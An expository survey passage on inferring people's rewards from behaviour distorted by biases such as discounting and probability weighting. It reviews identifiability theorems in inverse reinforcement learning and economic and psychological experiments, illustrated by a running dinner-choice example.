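Villin and colleagues (2026) similarly assume that a nearby reward explains the person's behaviour. They prove that the inferred reward then works about as well in new environments as the person's own policy would, with an error that shrinks as data grows. This is reassuring if the person does well, but if she consistently undervalues the future, the guarantee doesn't rule out an inferred reward that undervalues it too.

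### How small is small enough?

A model that always predicts behaviour to within half a percentage point can still infer a reward that ranks policies in almost exactly the opposite order to the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen, however small the error in behaviour, for every behavioural model in which small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, including the noisily rational model.

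Suppose cooking is better than the takeaway by 0.01 and β is 1. Ruth would then cook on 50.25% of evenings. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the learner infers that the takeaway is better by 0.01. The STARC distance is 1, the largest possible, although Ruth would lose at most 0.01 an evening by acting on the inferred reward.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Requiring large rewards would not avoid the problem, since large rewards can nearly cancel. If cooking were worth −86.49 and the lunch 100, cooking would still be better than the takeaway by only 0.01. One would have to assume that the choice itself matters to Ruth, for example that one dinner is better by at least 1. The learner would then predict that she cooks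 on at least 73% of evenings or at most 27%, and a shift of half a percentage point could not reverse its answer.

The theorem about discounting shows that if the learner assumes any discount factor other than the person's, however close, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be at or very near 0.5. This result doesn't rely on rewards near zero. Researchers' estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right factor.

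The cause is the same freedom to shift reward between dinner and lunch that makes hyperbolic discounters hard to learn from. Suppose Ruth discounts at 0.9 a day and the learner assumes 0.89. It knows that the takeaway is worth 3.5, and correctly infers from her choices that cooking is better by 2. Any rewards for which cooking plus 0.89 times the lunch equals 5.5 will fit. If software then plans for her with the correct factor of 0.9, it will calculate that cooking is better by

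2 + 0.01 × (inferred value of the lunch)

The software will choose the takeaway only if the learner has inferred that the lunch is worth less than −200 and that cooking is worth more than 183.5. The theorem allows these values because it places no limit on the rewards. A learner that assumed the lunch was worth between −20 and 20 would infer a gap between 1.8 and 2.2, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose.

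A wrong assumption about what actions do causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where someone who tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each result, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a person on the slippery grid would behave identically under either. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward function favours moving right and the second penalises it. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how slippery the grid is, some pairs of reward functions will mislead it in this way.

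### Why the results seem to disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they describe different problems. The table compares the assumptions behind each main result.

| | Chan and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, second theorem | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | 4 to 64 candidates | Any range in which one reward clearly fits best | Any reward function, unless restricted |
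| Measure of error | Probability given to the true reward | Ordinary distance between rewards | Difference in how they rank policies |
| Cases considered | Average over simulated people | Average over sets of observations | Worst case over all rewards |

How wrong the reward becomes probably depends most on the range of rewards that fit the behaviour. With a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues' limit on the error holds when one reward clearly fits best. Skalse and Abate's counterexample works because many rewards fit, including some with enormous values that nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique reward, which most real problems don't have, and for not establishing when strong log-concavity holds. Both criticisms are fair, and Hong and colleagues list the same points among their limitations. They also warn that anyone who relies on the limit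 where its conditions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

A worst-case analysis doesn't measure how often large errors occur. One pair of rewards is enough to show that a model isn't robust, even if the model would be accurate for almost everyone. Skalse and Abate suggest making their analysis less strict by specifying a set of rewards that people are likely to have, and a learner that prefers rewards from that set. If the model is robust within the set, the probability that the inference is accurate is at least the probability that the person's reward belongs to the set. The set might consist of simple rewards. To use this approach, a researcher would need good evidence about which rewards people have, and that evidence can't come only from inferences made with the same doubtful model.

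Most of the distortions described so far are large. Treating a 5% chance as 13%, or valuing tomorrow's lunch at half its worth, changes behaviour substantially, and none of the three analyses implies that this is safe to ignore. Hong and colleagues' theorem allows a large error when the divergence is large, and Chan and colleagues' simulations show that such errors occur. The disagreement is about the smaller errors that remain after someone has modelled the distortion. Skalse and Abate's results rule out relying on a nearly correct behavioural model alone, but leave open whether reasonable limits on the reward would make such a model good enough.

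Collecting more data of the same kind won't remove those remaining errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that a learner with the wrong behavioural model still has a well-defined reward to estimate, but that reward may not be the person's real one. The paper's error bounds apply to estimates of the reward the model implies, so a learner could meet them and still be wrong about what the person wants.

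None of this guarantees good results in a new environment either. Hong and colleagues point out that some environment could magnify any small disagreement between two rewards, so they bound the error in the reward rather than the loss from acting on it. Even with a perfect model of the person, a forecast like the one about Danish car taxes would need further assumptions to deal with the remaining ambiguity.

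*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) argues that a learner should get its behavioural model from data instead of assuming one, citing Skalse and Abate's earlier paper on misspecification and Hong and colleagues' adversarial theorem. The theorem is weak support for this, because it applies equally to learned and assumed models. Chan and colleagues' simulations are better support, because the learner in them gained a great deal from knowing roughly which bias a person had.

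## Can behaviour show which part is distortion and which is preference?

A learner that knows roughly which bias a person has can correct for it. Otherwise, it has to infer both the bias and the reward from the same choices. Evans and colleagues' learner did so with the walks to lunch, but it considered only a few kinds of bias. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a learner that allowed for every possible bias would learn nothing about the reward, even if it could predict everything the person would ever do.

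### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a behavioural model, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy if the behavioural model produces that policy when given the reward function.

Suppose Ruth always cooks from Monday to Thursday and buys a takeaway on Friday, when the leftovers would have to wait until Monday. Most people would guess that she likes having leftovers but gives less weight to a lunch three days away. The table shows three other pairs of preference and distortion that produce the same behaviour.

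| Kind of person | Reward function | Behavioural model |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever Ruth does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever Ruth does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 for everything | Cook from Monday to Thursday and buy a takeaway on Friday, whatever the reward |

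The behavioural model in the last row ignores the reward function, so it would produce the same policy whether Ruth loved or hated takeaways. This is enough to prove the theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some behavioural model turns that reward function into that policy.

Watching Ruth in new surroundings doesn't help, because we can extend all three pairs to cover whatever she does there. New surroundings narrowed the candidates for Cao and colleagues, but they assumed a known behavioural model. The anti-rational pair is an extreme version of the negative β that fitted Ruth's takeaways as well as a positive one did.

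A learner this ignorant can't protect the person from large losses either. Suppose software has to choose between two dinners for Ruth, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The wrong choice could lose her as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no other rule does better in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the software does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

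### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle might favour "Ruth likes leftovers and is a little short-sighted" over the pairs in the table. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

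A program that outputs a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the behavioural model to the reward function, and it will output Ruth's policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a few more instructions to output any of the pairs in the table. For the fully rational pair, those instructions define a reward function that gives 1 to the action Ruth would take and 0 to any other, and a behavioural model that picks the action with the highest reward. All three pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

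Suppose the shortest program for Ruth's policy is 10,000 bits long, and a conversion in either direction takes at most 50 bits. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 9,950 bits, and each pair in the table needs at most 10,050. A simplicity prior typically halves a candidate's probability for every extra bit. If the true pair needed 10,500 bits, it would be at least 2⁴⁵⁰ times less probable under this prior than the pair in which Ruth has no preferences.

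We can't use simplicity to distinguish the true pair of rewards and behavioural model from its opposite either. If we negate every reward and have the behavioural model reverse the signs again, the policy stays the same and the program grows by only a few bits.

### What the argument assumes about simplicity

The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could build the answer into a language, for example by letting a single symbol stand for the true pair and making every other pair take millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which steps like adding a minus sign or finding the largest number are short. They don't define "reasonable" exactly, but ordinary programming languages meet the condition.

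They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true pair is more complex than the ones in the table. One of their reasons is that a realistic account of bias needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This reason isn't enough, because Ruth's policy already contains every such detail about her. The better reason is that judgements about what is rational seem to need information that isn't in the policy. For example, people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

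The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false. Stating what Ruth wants and how she plans may be the shortest way to describe what she does in every situation, just as a chess program may be the shortest description of its own moves. The true pair would then be about as simple as the policy. But so would its opposite and the three pairs in the table, so the true pair could at best tie with them in simplicity.

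Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones wouldn't exclude a pair with no preferences, which runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring a simple reward function wouldn't exclude that pair either, and requiring a simple behavioural model wouldn't exclude the fully rational one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a pair that used one of these explanations in some situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

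### Assumptions from outside the data

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, and every method so far has relied on some. The noisily rational model, for example, assumes that β is positive.

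Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is another action the learner has to interpret. The learner can treat her answer as evidence about her reward only by assuming that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

Researchers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting as if his is even stronger. She calls, so the better hand now wins the money. She might want the money, and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

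If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above or below a half. But we would have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represents that estimate. For a human Alice, we would have to find the equivalent of that variable in her brain.

A very weak assumption is enough to reject the pairs in the table, since hardly anyone would believe that Ruth always does what she most dislikes. But it leaves many pairs that are more plausible. For example, it doesn't settle whether Ruth undervalues Monday's lunch or simply dislikes three-day-old food. The practical question is how much a learner has to assume before it can use data to choose between the remaining pairs.

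### Learning the bias with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. They replaced the behavioural model with a differentiable planner, a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. It is called differentiable because one can calculate how a small change in any of its inputs or internal weights would change the policy. If the rewards are known, an algorithm can use these calculations to adjust the weights until the network behaves like the person. If the weights are fixed, it can adjust the rewards in the same way.

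The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This wasn't enough to get around the theorem, so they tried two versions of the method, each with something added. The first version learned how the person planned from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 policies. The second had no known rewards and assumed that the person was close to rational. It first learned to imitate simulated people who planned perfectly, then adjusted its weights and its reward estimates together to fit 8,000 policies from the biased person.

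The people were all simulated, and they moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which held rewards or penalties. There were six types of people. One planned perfectly. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naively and one with foresight. One planned only a few steps ahead. The last two were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, that a move would have its most likely result. Each type had versions with and without random error. Shah and colleagues planned the best route for each inferred reward and measured what percentage of the greatest possible true reward it earned. The table gives the averages.

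| Behavioural model | People without random error | People with random error | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near-rational and adjusts | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96 | 48 | 72 |

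On average, both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions. But when people made no random errors, learning their biases was no better than assuming they had none. Much of the overall improvement came from handling random error. The results for hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors were the clearest sign that the network had learned a systematic bias. For this group, the network given known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed noisy rationality.

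Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network outweighed the gain from learning the bias. With perfect planners, an exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, while the two learning methods earned between 86% and 89%. The exact calculation also did better for every biased person without random error. The conclusion holds for those people but not for the whole set, because the exact calculation failed badly with some of the people who made random errors. A better network might keep more of the benefit of learning the bias.

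A route that goes straight to the best square and stays there earns nearly the full score, so a learner could also score well while misjudging the other six. In Ruth's case, that would be like finding her favourite dinner without knowing how much she likes the others.

A further test illustrates the theorem. When the researchers left out the initial training on perfect planners, adjusting the weights and rewards together earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version best predicted what people would do on new maps with the same rewards. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near-rational. It had found weights and rewards that together described the behaviour well but were almost useless as an account of what the person wanted.

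### How economists separate impatience from preference

Economists study a narrower version of the problem. They usually assume that people are noisily rational and have correct expectations, so only the reward function and the discount factor are unknown. John Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, proved that choices alone can't separate the two, because for any discount factor, some reward function explains the choices perfectly (discussed in Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*).

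Ruth's original dinners show why. She cooks on 88% of evenings, so cooking is better than the takeaway by 2. If the lunch is worth 5 and she discounts at 0.9, cooking itself must be worth 1. At 0.5 it must be worth 3, and if she ignores tomorrow, it must be worth 5.5. Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

A better solution is to find a factor that changes future payoffs but not today's. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. If people respond to that factor today, they must be thinking about the future, and the size of their response shows how much weight they give it.

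Abbring and Daljord take an example from Medicare Part D, an American insurance programme for prescription drugs. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient just below $2,510 pays the same for today's prescription as one far below that limit, but filling it will make her next prescription more expensive. If she thinks ahead, she will buy less as she approaches the limit.

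To see how this gives a number, suppose that a patient decides each month whether to buy a $100 drug, and that December is the last month of the insurance year. The choice probabilities here are invented. In December, patients who would pay $25 buy the drug 80% of the time, and patients who would pay $100 buy it 40% of the time. If not buying is worth 0 and β is 1, the noisily rational model gives the value of having the choice as

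value of December = −log(probability of not buying)

This is −log 0.2, or 1.6, at the low price and −log 0.6, or 0.5, at the high one. Facing the high price in December therefore leaves a patient worse off by 1.1.

Now compare two patients in November. One has spent $1,500 so far, so buying the drug won't affect her price in December. The other has spent $2,410, so buying it will take her to the limit. Both pay $25 today. If the first buys 80% of the time and the second 60%, the log of their odds falls from 1.39 to 0.41, a difference of 0.98. Since

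change in log odds today = γ × change in the value of next month

the monthly discount factor is 0.98/1.1, or about 0.9. A patient who ignored December would buy 80% of the time in both cases, and one who gave it full weight would buy 57% of the time near the limit. A figure outside this range would show that some assumption was wrong. Exclusion restrictions can therefore sometimes fail a test, whereas the unrestricted model can explain any choices at all.

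The calculation gives a single answer because nothing follows December. With many later months, the value of the next one also depends on the discount factor, and several discount factors may fit. Abbring and Daljord give an example in which 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well. The person might care little about a large difference in her future or a lot about a small one. Abbring and Daljord also prove that, under mild conditions, only a finite number of discount factors fit, apart from those very close to 1.

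An exclusion restriction can separate impatience from preference, but it can't separate impatience from a false belief, so the method still depends on the person knowing what lies ahead. A patient who had never heard of the $2,510 limit would buy 80% of the time on both sides of the comparison, and an economist would infer that she didn't care about the future at all.

In practice, researchers also tend to assume a particular formula for the payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that this makes it unclear how much of the answer comes from the exclusion restriction and how much from the formula. But *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows that restrictions on the shape of the payoffs can themselves identify the discount factor.

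### Adding present bias

For a present-biased person, we need to find both γ and the factor c that shrinks all future rewards. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the November comparison would reveal only the product cγ, because that is the weight she gives to December. The 0.9 in the example could mean that γ is 0.9 and she has no present bias, or that γ is 0.99 and c is about 0.9.

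Separating c from γ requires a third month. In October, the patient gives November a weight of cγ and December a weight of cγ², so December counts γ times as much as November. But if she is sophisticated, she also knows that when November comes, she will give December a weight of only cγ relative to November. Her October choices depend on both of these relative weights, so a second exclusion restriction in October can usually separate c from γ.

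With realistic amounts of data, however, the separate estimates are likely to be poor, because the two numbers affect the predicted choices in almost the same way. The data can determine their product accurately and still leave each number uncertain. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for behaviour that only present bias explains, such as giving up future options for no immediate benefit. The gym visitor who would pay to make herself exercise is one example. Their method also assumes that people foresee their own present bias, and it doesn't extend easily to people who don't.

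Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that in a model with a fixed end date, changes in people's choices over time can identify present bias, the discount factor and the rewards together. The result also holds for sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias.

### Returning a set of rewards

Another response is to keep a set of possible reward functions rather than look for a single one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), the user states the most that each person could be losing by choosing imperfectly. The learner then keeps every reward function under which each person's loss is within that limit. The method doesn't model how people make mistakes.

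Suppose Ruth buys a takeaway on 80% of evenings and the user declares that she loses at most 1.6 per evening on average. If cooking is better, she loses 80% of the difference on average, so the difference is at most 2. If the takeaway is better, she loses only 20% of the difference, so it could be as large as 8. A colleague with the same rewards cooks on 70% of evenings and loses at most 0.9 on average. By the same reasoning, cooking can be better by at most 3 and the takeaway by at most 1.3. Together, the two sets of choices imply that cooking is better by at most 2 or the takeaway by at most 1.3.

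This range just includes the true gap of 2 in favour of cooking, whereas the noisily rational model got the direction wrong. But the range doesn't show which dinner is better, and it depends on the declared limits. If the user had declared that Ruth loses at most 1, the range would have allowed cooking to be better by at most 1.25, which excludes the true gap. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them gradually.

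They prove that the set never grows as people are added, provided that the limits are correct, and that it can lead to the right policy even if nobody acts well, as long as people make different mistakes. Their simulation used a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated person knew about only one shortcut. The researchers scored each inferred reward by how much the truly best routes would lose under it. This loss fell from 0.389 with one person to 0.043 with all 20. With a whole-route model like Ziebart and colleagues', it stayed at about 0.55, because most people ignored any given shortcut, which under that model implies that the shortcut was worth little.

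Delay, probability and vividness tend to distort many people's choices in the same direction, so these conditions may be hard to meet. For example, if everyone undervalues tomorrow's lunch, no one's behaviour will show what it is worth. The set also always includes a reward function that assigns everything the same value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues choose from the set the reward function under which people do best compared with a policy known to be bad. This again assumes that people mostly act on what they want.

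### Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

A person's mistakes may also fade with experience. If they do, her later choices can reveal what she wanted all along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer could infer from watching her learn, under two assumptions about how she learns.

One possible assumption is that the person has no regret in the long run, which means that her average loss compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. If Ruth moves to a new town and tries every lunch place before settling on the noodle shop, the observer can keep guessing that her latest choice is her favourite. The observer's total loss from acting on these guesses will be hardly greater than hers. But in general it can't infer anything else. Once she eats only noodles, her choices don't show whether the café is a close second or awful.

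The other assumption is that she always chooses noisily rationally based on her current estimate of each reward, and that these estimates approach the truth. She will then keep choosing worse options occasionally, but less often the worse they are. The observer can therefore work out how much worse each option is by counting all her choices and inverting the noisily rational formula.

Suppose the café is better than the noodle shop by 2 and β is 1, but Ruth doesn't know this for her first 20 lunches and splits them equally between the two. After that she goes to the café 88% of the time. After 40 lunches, her overall record implies a gap of 0.8, and after 200 it implies a gap of 1.7. The early lunches matter less as the record grows, and the paper proves a limit on the total error that depends on how quickly she learns. As before, the observer has to know β.

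Both assumptions avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by requiring the person to end up choosing well, apart from random error. That is reasonable when experience corrects the mistake, as with a false belief about an oven, but not when someone undervalues tomorrow's lunch every evening for years. An observer that expected her to have learned by now would treat her takeaways as especially good evidence that she preferred them.

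### Can language models supply the missing knowledge?

If people share assumptions about what others want and how they err, a language model might have learned them from human writing. Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024). They had several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predict people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the highest average payoff more often than they really did. But when the models inferred preferences from someone's choices, their inferences closely matched those of human judges, who also tend to expect others to be rational. The models seemed to have learned how people interpret each other rather than how people choose, though newer models may predict choices better.

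Researchers can also train a language model on the choices themselves, as Binz, Akata and colleagues did in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained their model, Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did, and it could also predict choices in some new kinds of task.

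Researchers dispute how much Centaur understands of those tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to always give a particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the data other than the instructions.

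Even a perfect version of Centaur would supply only a policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes that the policy is perfectly known. Centaur could be more useful as a source of examples with known rewards. In many of the experiments, participants were trying to earn points or money, so a learner could compare what they did with what would have earned the most, as in the version of Shah and colleagues' method that received known rewards. The learner would then have to assume that people misjudge a delayed lunch in the same way as delayed points.

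## Is a distortion a mistake or part of what the person wants?

Suppose Ruth cooks on half of her evenings because tomorrow's lunch, which is worth 5 to her when she eats it, counts for only 2.5 when she decides at the office door. An assistant could make sure she cooks by ordering the ingredients, but each order would leave her worse off by 1 on the same scale. If she halves the lunch's value by mistake, the assistant should correct it using the standard weight of 0.9. Cooking is then better by 2, so the order is worth placing on any evening when she would otherwise buy the takeaway. But if she really does care half as much about tomorrow as about today, the two dinners are equally good, and every order makes her worse off by 1 with no benefit.

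Both instructions are consistent with the same evenings, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that watching more evenings won't help us choose between them without an assumption from outside the data. We might find that assumption by asking why the lunch counts for less.

### Discounting without impatience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a perfectly patient person, who cares as much about a reward next month as about one today. To decide, she has to imagine how good each reward will be, and the further away it is, the less accurately she imagines it.

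Let u be the true value of a reward t periods away. The person imagines this value as a signal, s, which equals u plus random noise. The noise has mean zero and variance n × t, so its variance grows by n with each period of delay. Suppose she also knows from experience that the values of rewards of this kind have mean zero and variance v.

Bayes' rule tells her to weight each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Because the average from experience is zero, only the signal contributes to the total:

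estimate = s × (1/nt) / (1/nt + 1/v) = s / (1 + kt), where k = n/v

Over many occasions the noise in s averages out, which leaves

average perceived value = u / (1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, although the derivation doesn't assume that Ruth is impatient. If the value of her possible lunches has a variance of 4, and each day of delay adds noise with a variance of 1, then k is 0.25, and she counts a lunch four days away at half its worth because she is unsure how good it will be.

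The shape of the discount curve depends on how the noise grows with delay. Discounting is exponential only if the variance rises exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson call a heroic assumption. If the variance rises at a constant or slowing rate, the person seems to grow more patient as delays get longer, as people in experiments do.

The assumption that the average is zero also matters. Gabaix and Laibson defend it partly because good and bad events are both common, but they also work through a case where the average is 1 and k is 0.1. The perceived value of a reward worth 3 shrinks towards 1 as the reward moves further away, much as in ordinary discounting. A reward worth 0.5 seems better with delay. An outcome worth −1 seems neutral at ten periods and attractive beyond that. At twenty periods its perceived value is about 0.3, so a learner that allowed only for discounting would infer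 that the person likes something that will harm her.

Gabaix and Laibson also imagine what they call a confused social scientist, who assumes that this person discounts the future and fits a standard choice model to her decisions. The model fits perfectly. It recovers how much she values each outcome and a discount function of 1/(1 + kt), so the scientist reports that she is impatient. An assistant that relied on this report would keep discounting her future rewards even when it knew exactly what they would be worth.

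Their example of a driver who notices a pothole in the distance shows why that would be wrong. Swerving has a value of −2 and hitting this pothole −4. Most potholes are small, with an average value of −1 and a variance of 1, and the noise in what the driver sees at this distance has a variance of 9. On average, drivers estimate the damage at −1 − 3/10, or −1.3, so they don't swerve. Nobody would say that these drivers care less about damage because it is a few seconds away. Their estimate is the best they can make from what they see, and a system with a better view of the road should still warn them.

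### Testing for noisy judgement

The same kind of shrinking can make people look averse to risk. People turn down small gambles that are clearly favourable on average, and often answer the same question differently when asked again. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, explain both facts by assuming that people represent amounts of money imprecisely. They test the model against how often participants in a laboratory experiment chose each option.

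Suppose the imprecision affects the logarithm of an amount, so that $10 and $20 are as easy to tell apart as $100 and $200. Someone who allows for it will move her estimates towards a typical amount, which makes the ratio between any two amounts seem smaller. If the perceived ratio is the true one raised to the power 0.8, an even chance of winning X is as attractive as $10 for certain when

0.5 × (X/10)^0.8 = 1

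This gives an X of about $24, whereas $20 would be enough for someone who saw the amounts accurately and wanted only the highest average payoff. A learner that ignored the imprecision would infer that each extra dollar mattered less to her than the last. Khaw and colleagues describe this risk aversion as a perceptual bias that is nonetheless the best response to an imprecise picture of the choice.

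Enke and Graeber (2023) apply a similar idea to probabilities in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. In their model, a person who finds a choice hard moves her answer towards an intermediate default. If she gives her own calculation a weight of 70% and the default is 50%, she treats a 5% chance as 18.5% and a 95% chance as 81.5%. This resembles probability weighting in prospect theory, but the size of the distortion depends on how hard she finds the problem.

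To measure that difficulty, they asked 500 people what various lottery tickets were worth to them, and then how certain they were that the ticket's true value to them was within 50 cents of their answer. People expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their answers. The answers they doubted most varied least with the probabilities. When people had no doubt, the median answer showed essentially no probability weighting. Writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions increased the doubt and the distortion.

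The link between doubt and distortion is a correlation, and Enke and Graeber don't claim that the noise causes the distortion. For example, people who multiply the prize by its probability will be sure of their answer and show no probability weighting. The experiment with algebraic expressions is stronger evidence, because what people want from a lottery shouldn't depend on how the experimenter writes the odds.

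### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless versions of them. He asked 184 people to value sets of 100 boxes, such as one with $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in the other ten. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, she received the average of all the boxes. The mirror in this example pays $22.50 for certain, so valuing it at anything else is a mistake.

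People made much the same errors in both versions. They overvalued sets with 10 or 25 full boxes and undervalued those with 75 or 90, and both errors reversed when the boxes held losses. This pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and the apparent aversion to losses was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one version also tended to deviate more in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory describes is errors people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences.

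In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) presents a different explanation, based on a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka. Three quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who answered every question correctly mostly valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts, which suggests that the distortion is related to risk.

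Confused people could produce the pattern in a group's average answers even if no one in the group has a particular bias. Suppose 30% of participants give random answers between $0 and $25, which average $12.50, and everyone else answers correctly. The average valuation will then be $5.50 for the mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for the mirror worth $22.50, so the group will seem to overvalue the first and undervalue the second.

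In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people's errors fell sharply as they went along. He also shows that the disagreement depends on whether one uses the median or the mean. Among people who made no errors on these questions, the median valuation of the mirrors was about right, but the mean still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of their deviations went that way, and their valuations of mirrors and lotteries remained strongly correlated.

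A later critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of participants gave a lower value to 90 boxes of $25 than to ten, which no theory of preference could justify. Participants who avoided this error valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

These analyses show that difficulty and confusion can produce something that looks like probability weighting, but not that they explain most of the weighting in people who understand the choice. An assistant that used the average curve to correct everyone would therefore correct some people for an error they don't make. It would do better to give each person a few riskless problems of the same form. If Ruth values these correctly and still pays too much for raffle tickets, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

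### The same experiment with delays

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) used the same method to study discounting. In the study, 500 people valued delayed payments, such as $50 in twelve months. They also valued an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4% twelve times, which involves the same calculation as exponential discounting but no delay. That payment is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31.

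People undervalued payments that had shrunk only a few times and greatly overvalued those that had shrunk many times, so their answers followed a hyperbolic pattern even though nobody had to wait. A standard analysis of these answers would show present bias, with every delayed reward losing 15% of its value (a c of 0.85). People's answers to the two kinds of question correlated at 0.34. In a separate experiment with 645 people, those who were confident in their choices between earlier and later payments discounted almost exponentially.

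Present bias may still be real. Enke and colleagues recommend testing for it by delaying both payments by the same length of time and checking whether people become more patient. The interval between the payments stays the same, so the difficulty of comparing them does too, and estimates from this design were not inflated in the same way. The experiments also used sums of money, which are harder to compare across months than a takeaway and tomorrow's lunch.

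### Would the distortion shrink if she knew more?

We can test the perceptual account by giving a person better information, more experience or more time to think. A distortion should shrink if it comes from misperceiving the outcome, but remain if it is a preference.

Suppose Ruth's k is 1, so she halves the value of tomorrow's lunch and cooks on half of evenings. The assistant starts describing both meals in equal detail before she leaves the office, which cuts the variance of the noise in her forecast of the lunch to a quarter of what it was. If that noise is why she halves the lunch's value, her k falls to 0.25 and the lunch counts for 4. Cooking then has a perceived value of 5 against 3.5 for the takeaway, so with a β of 1 she cooks on 82% of evenings. If she halves the lunch's value because she cares less about tomorrow, the description should make no difference.

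Gabaix and Laibson collect much evidence that impatience shrinks in this way. Monkeys that choose between abstract rewards on a screen seem to discount them by 10% a second, but very little when the same choice takes the form of foraging for food. People who had an extra hour to think before dividing a task over time chose more patiently. When researchers taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would grow if they delayed retirement, the share working a year later was four percentage points higher.

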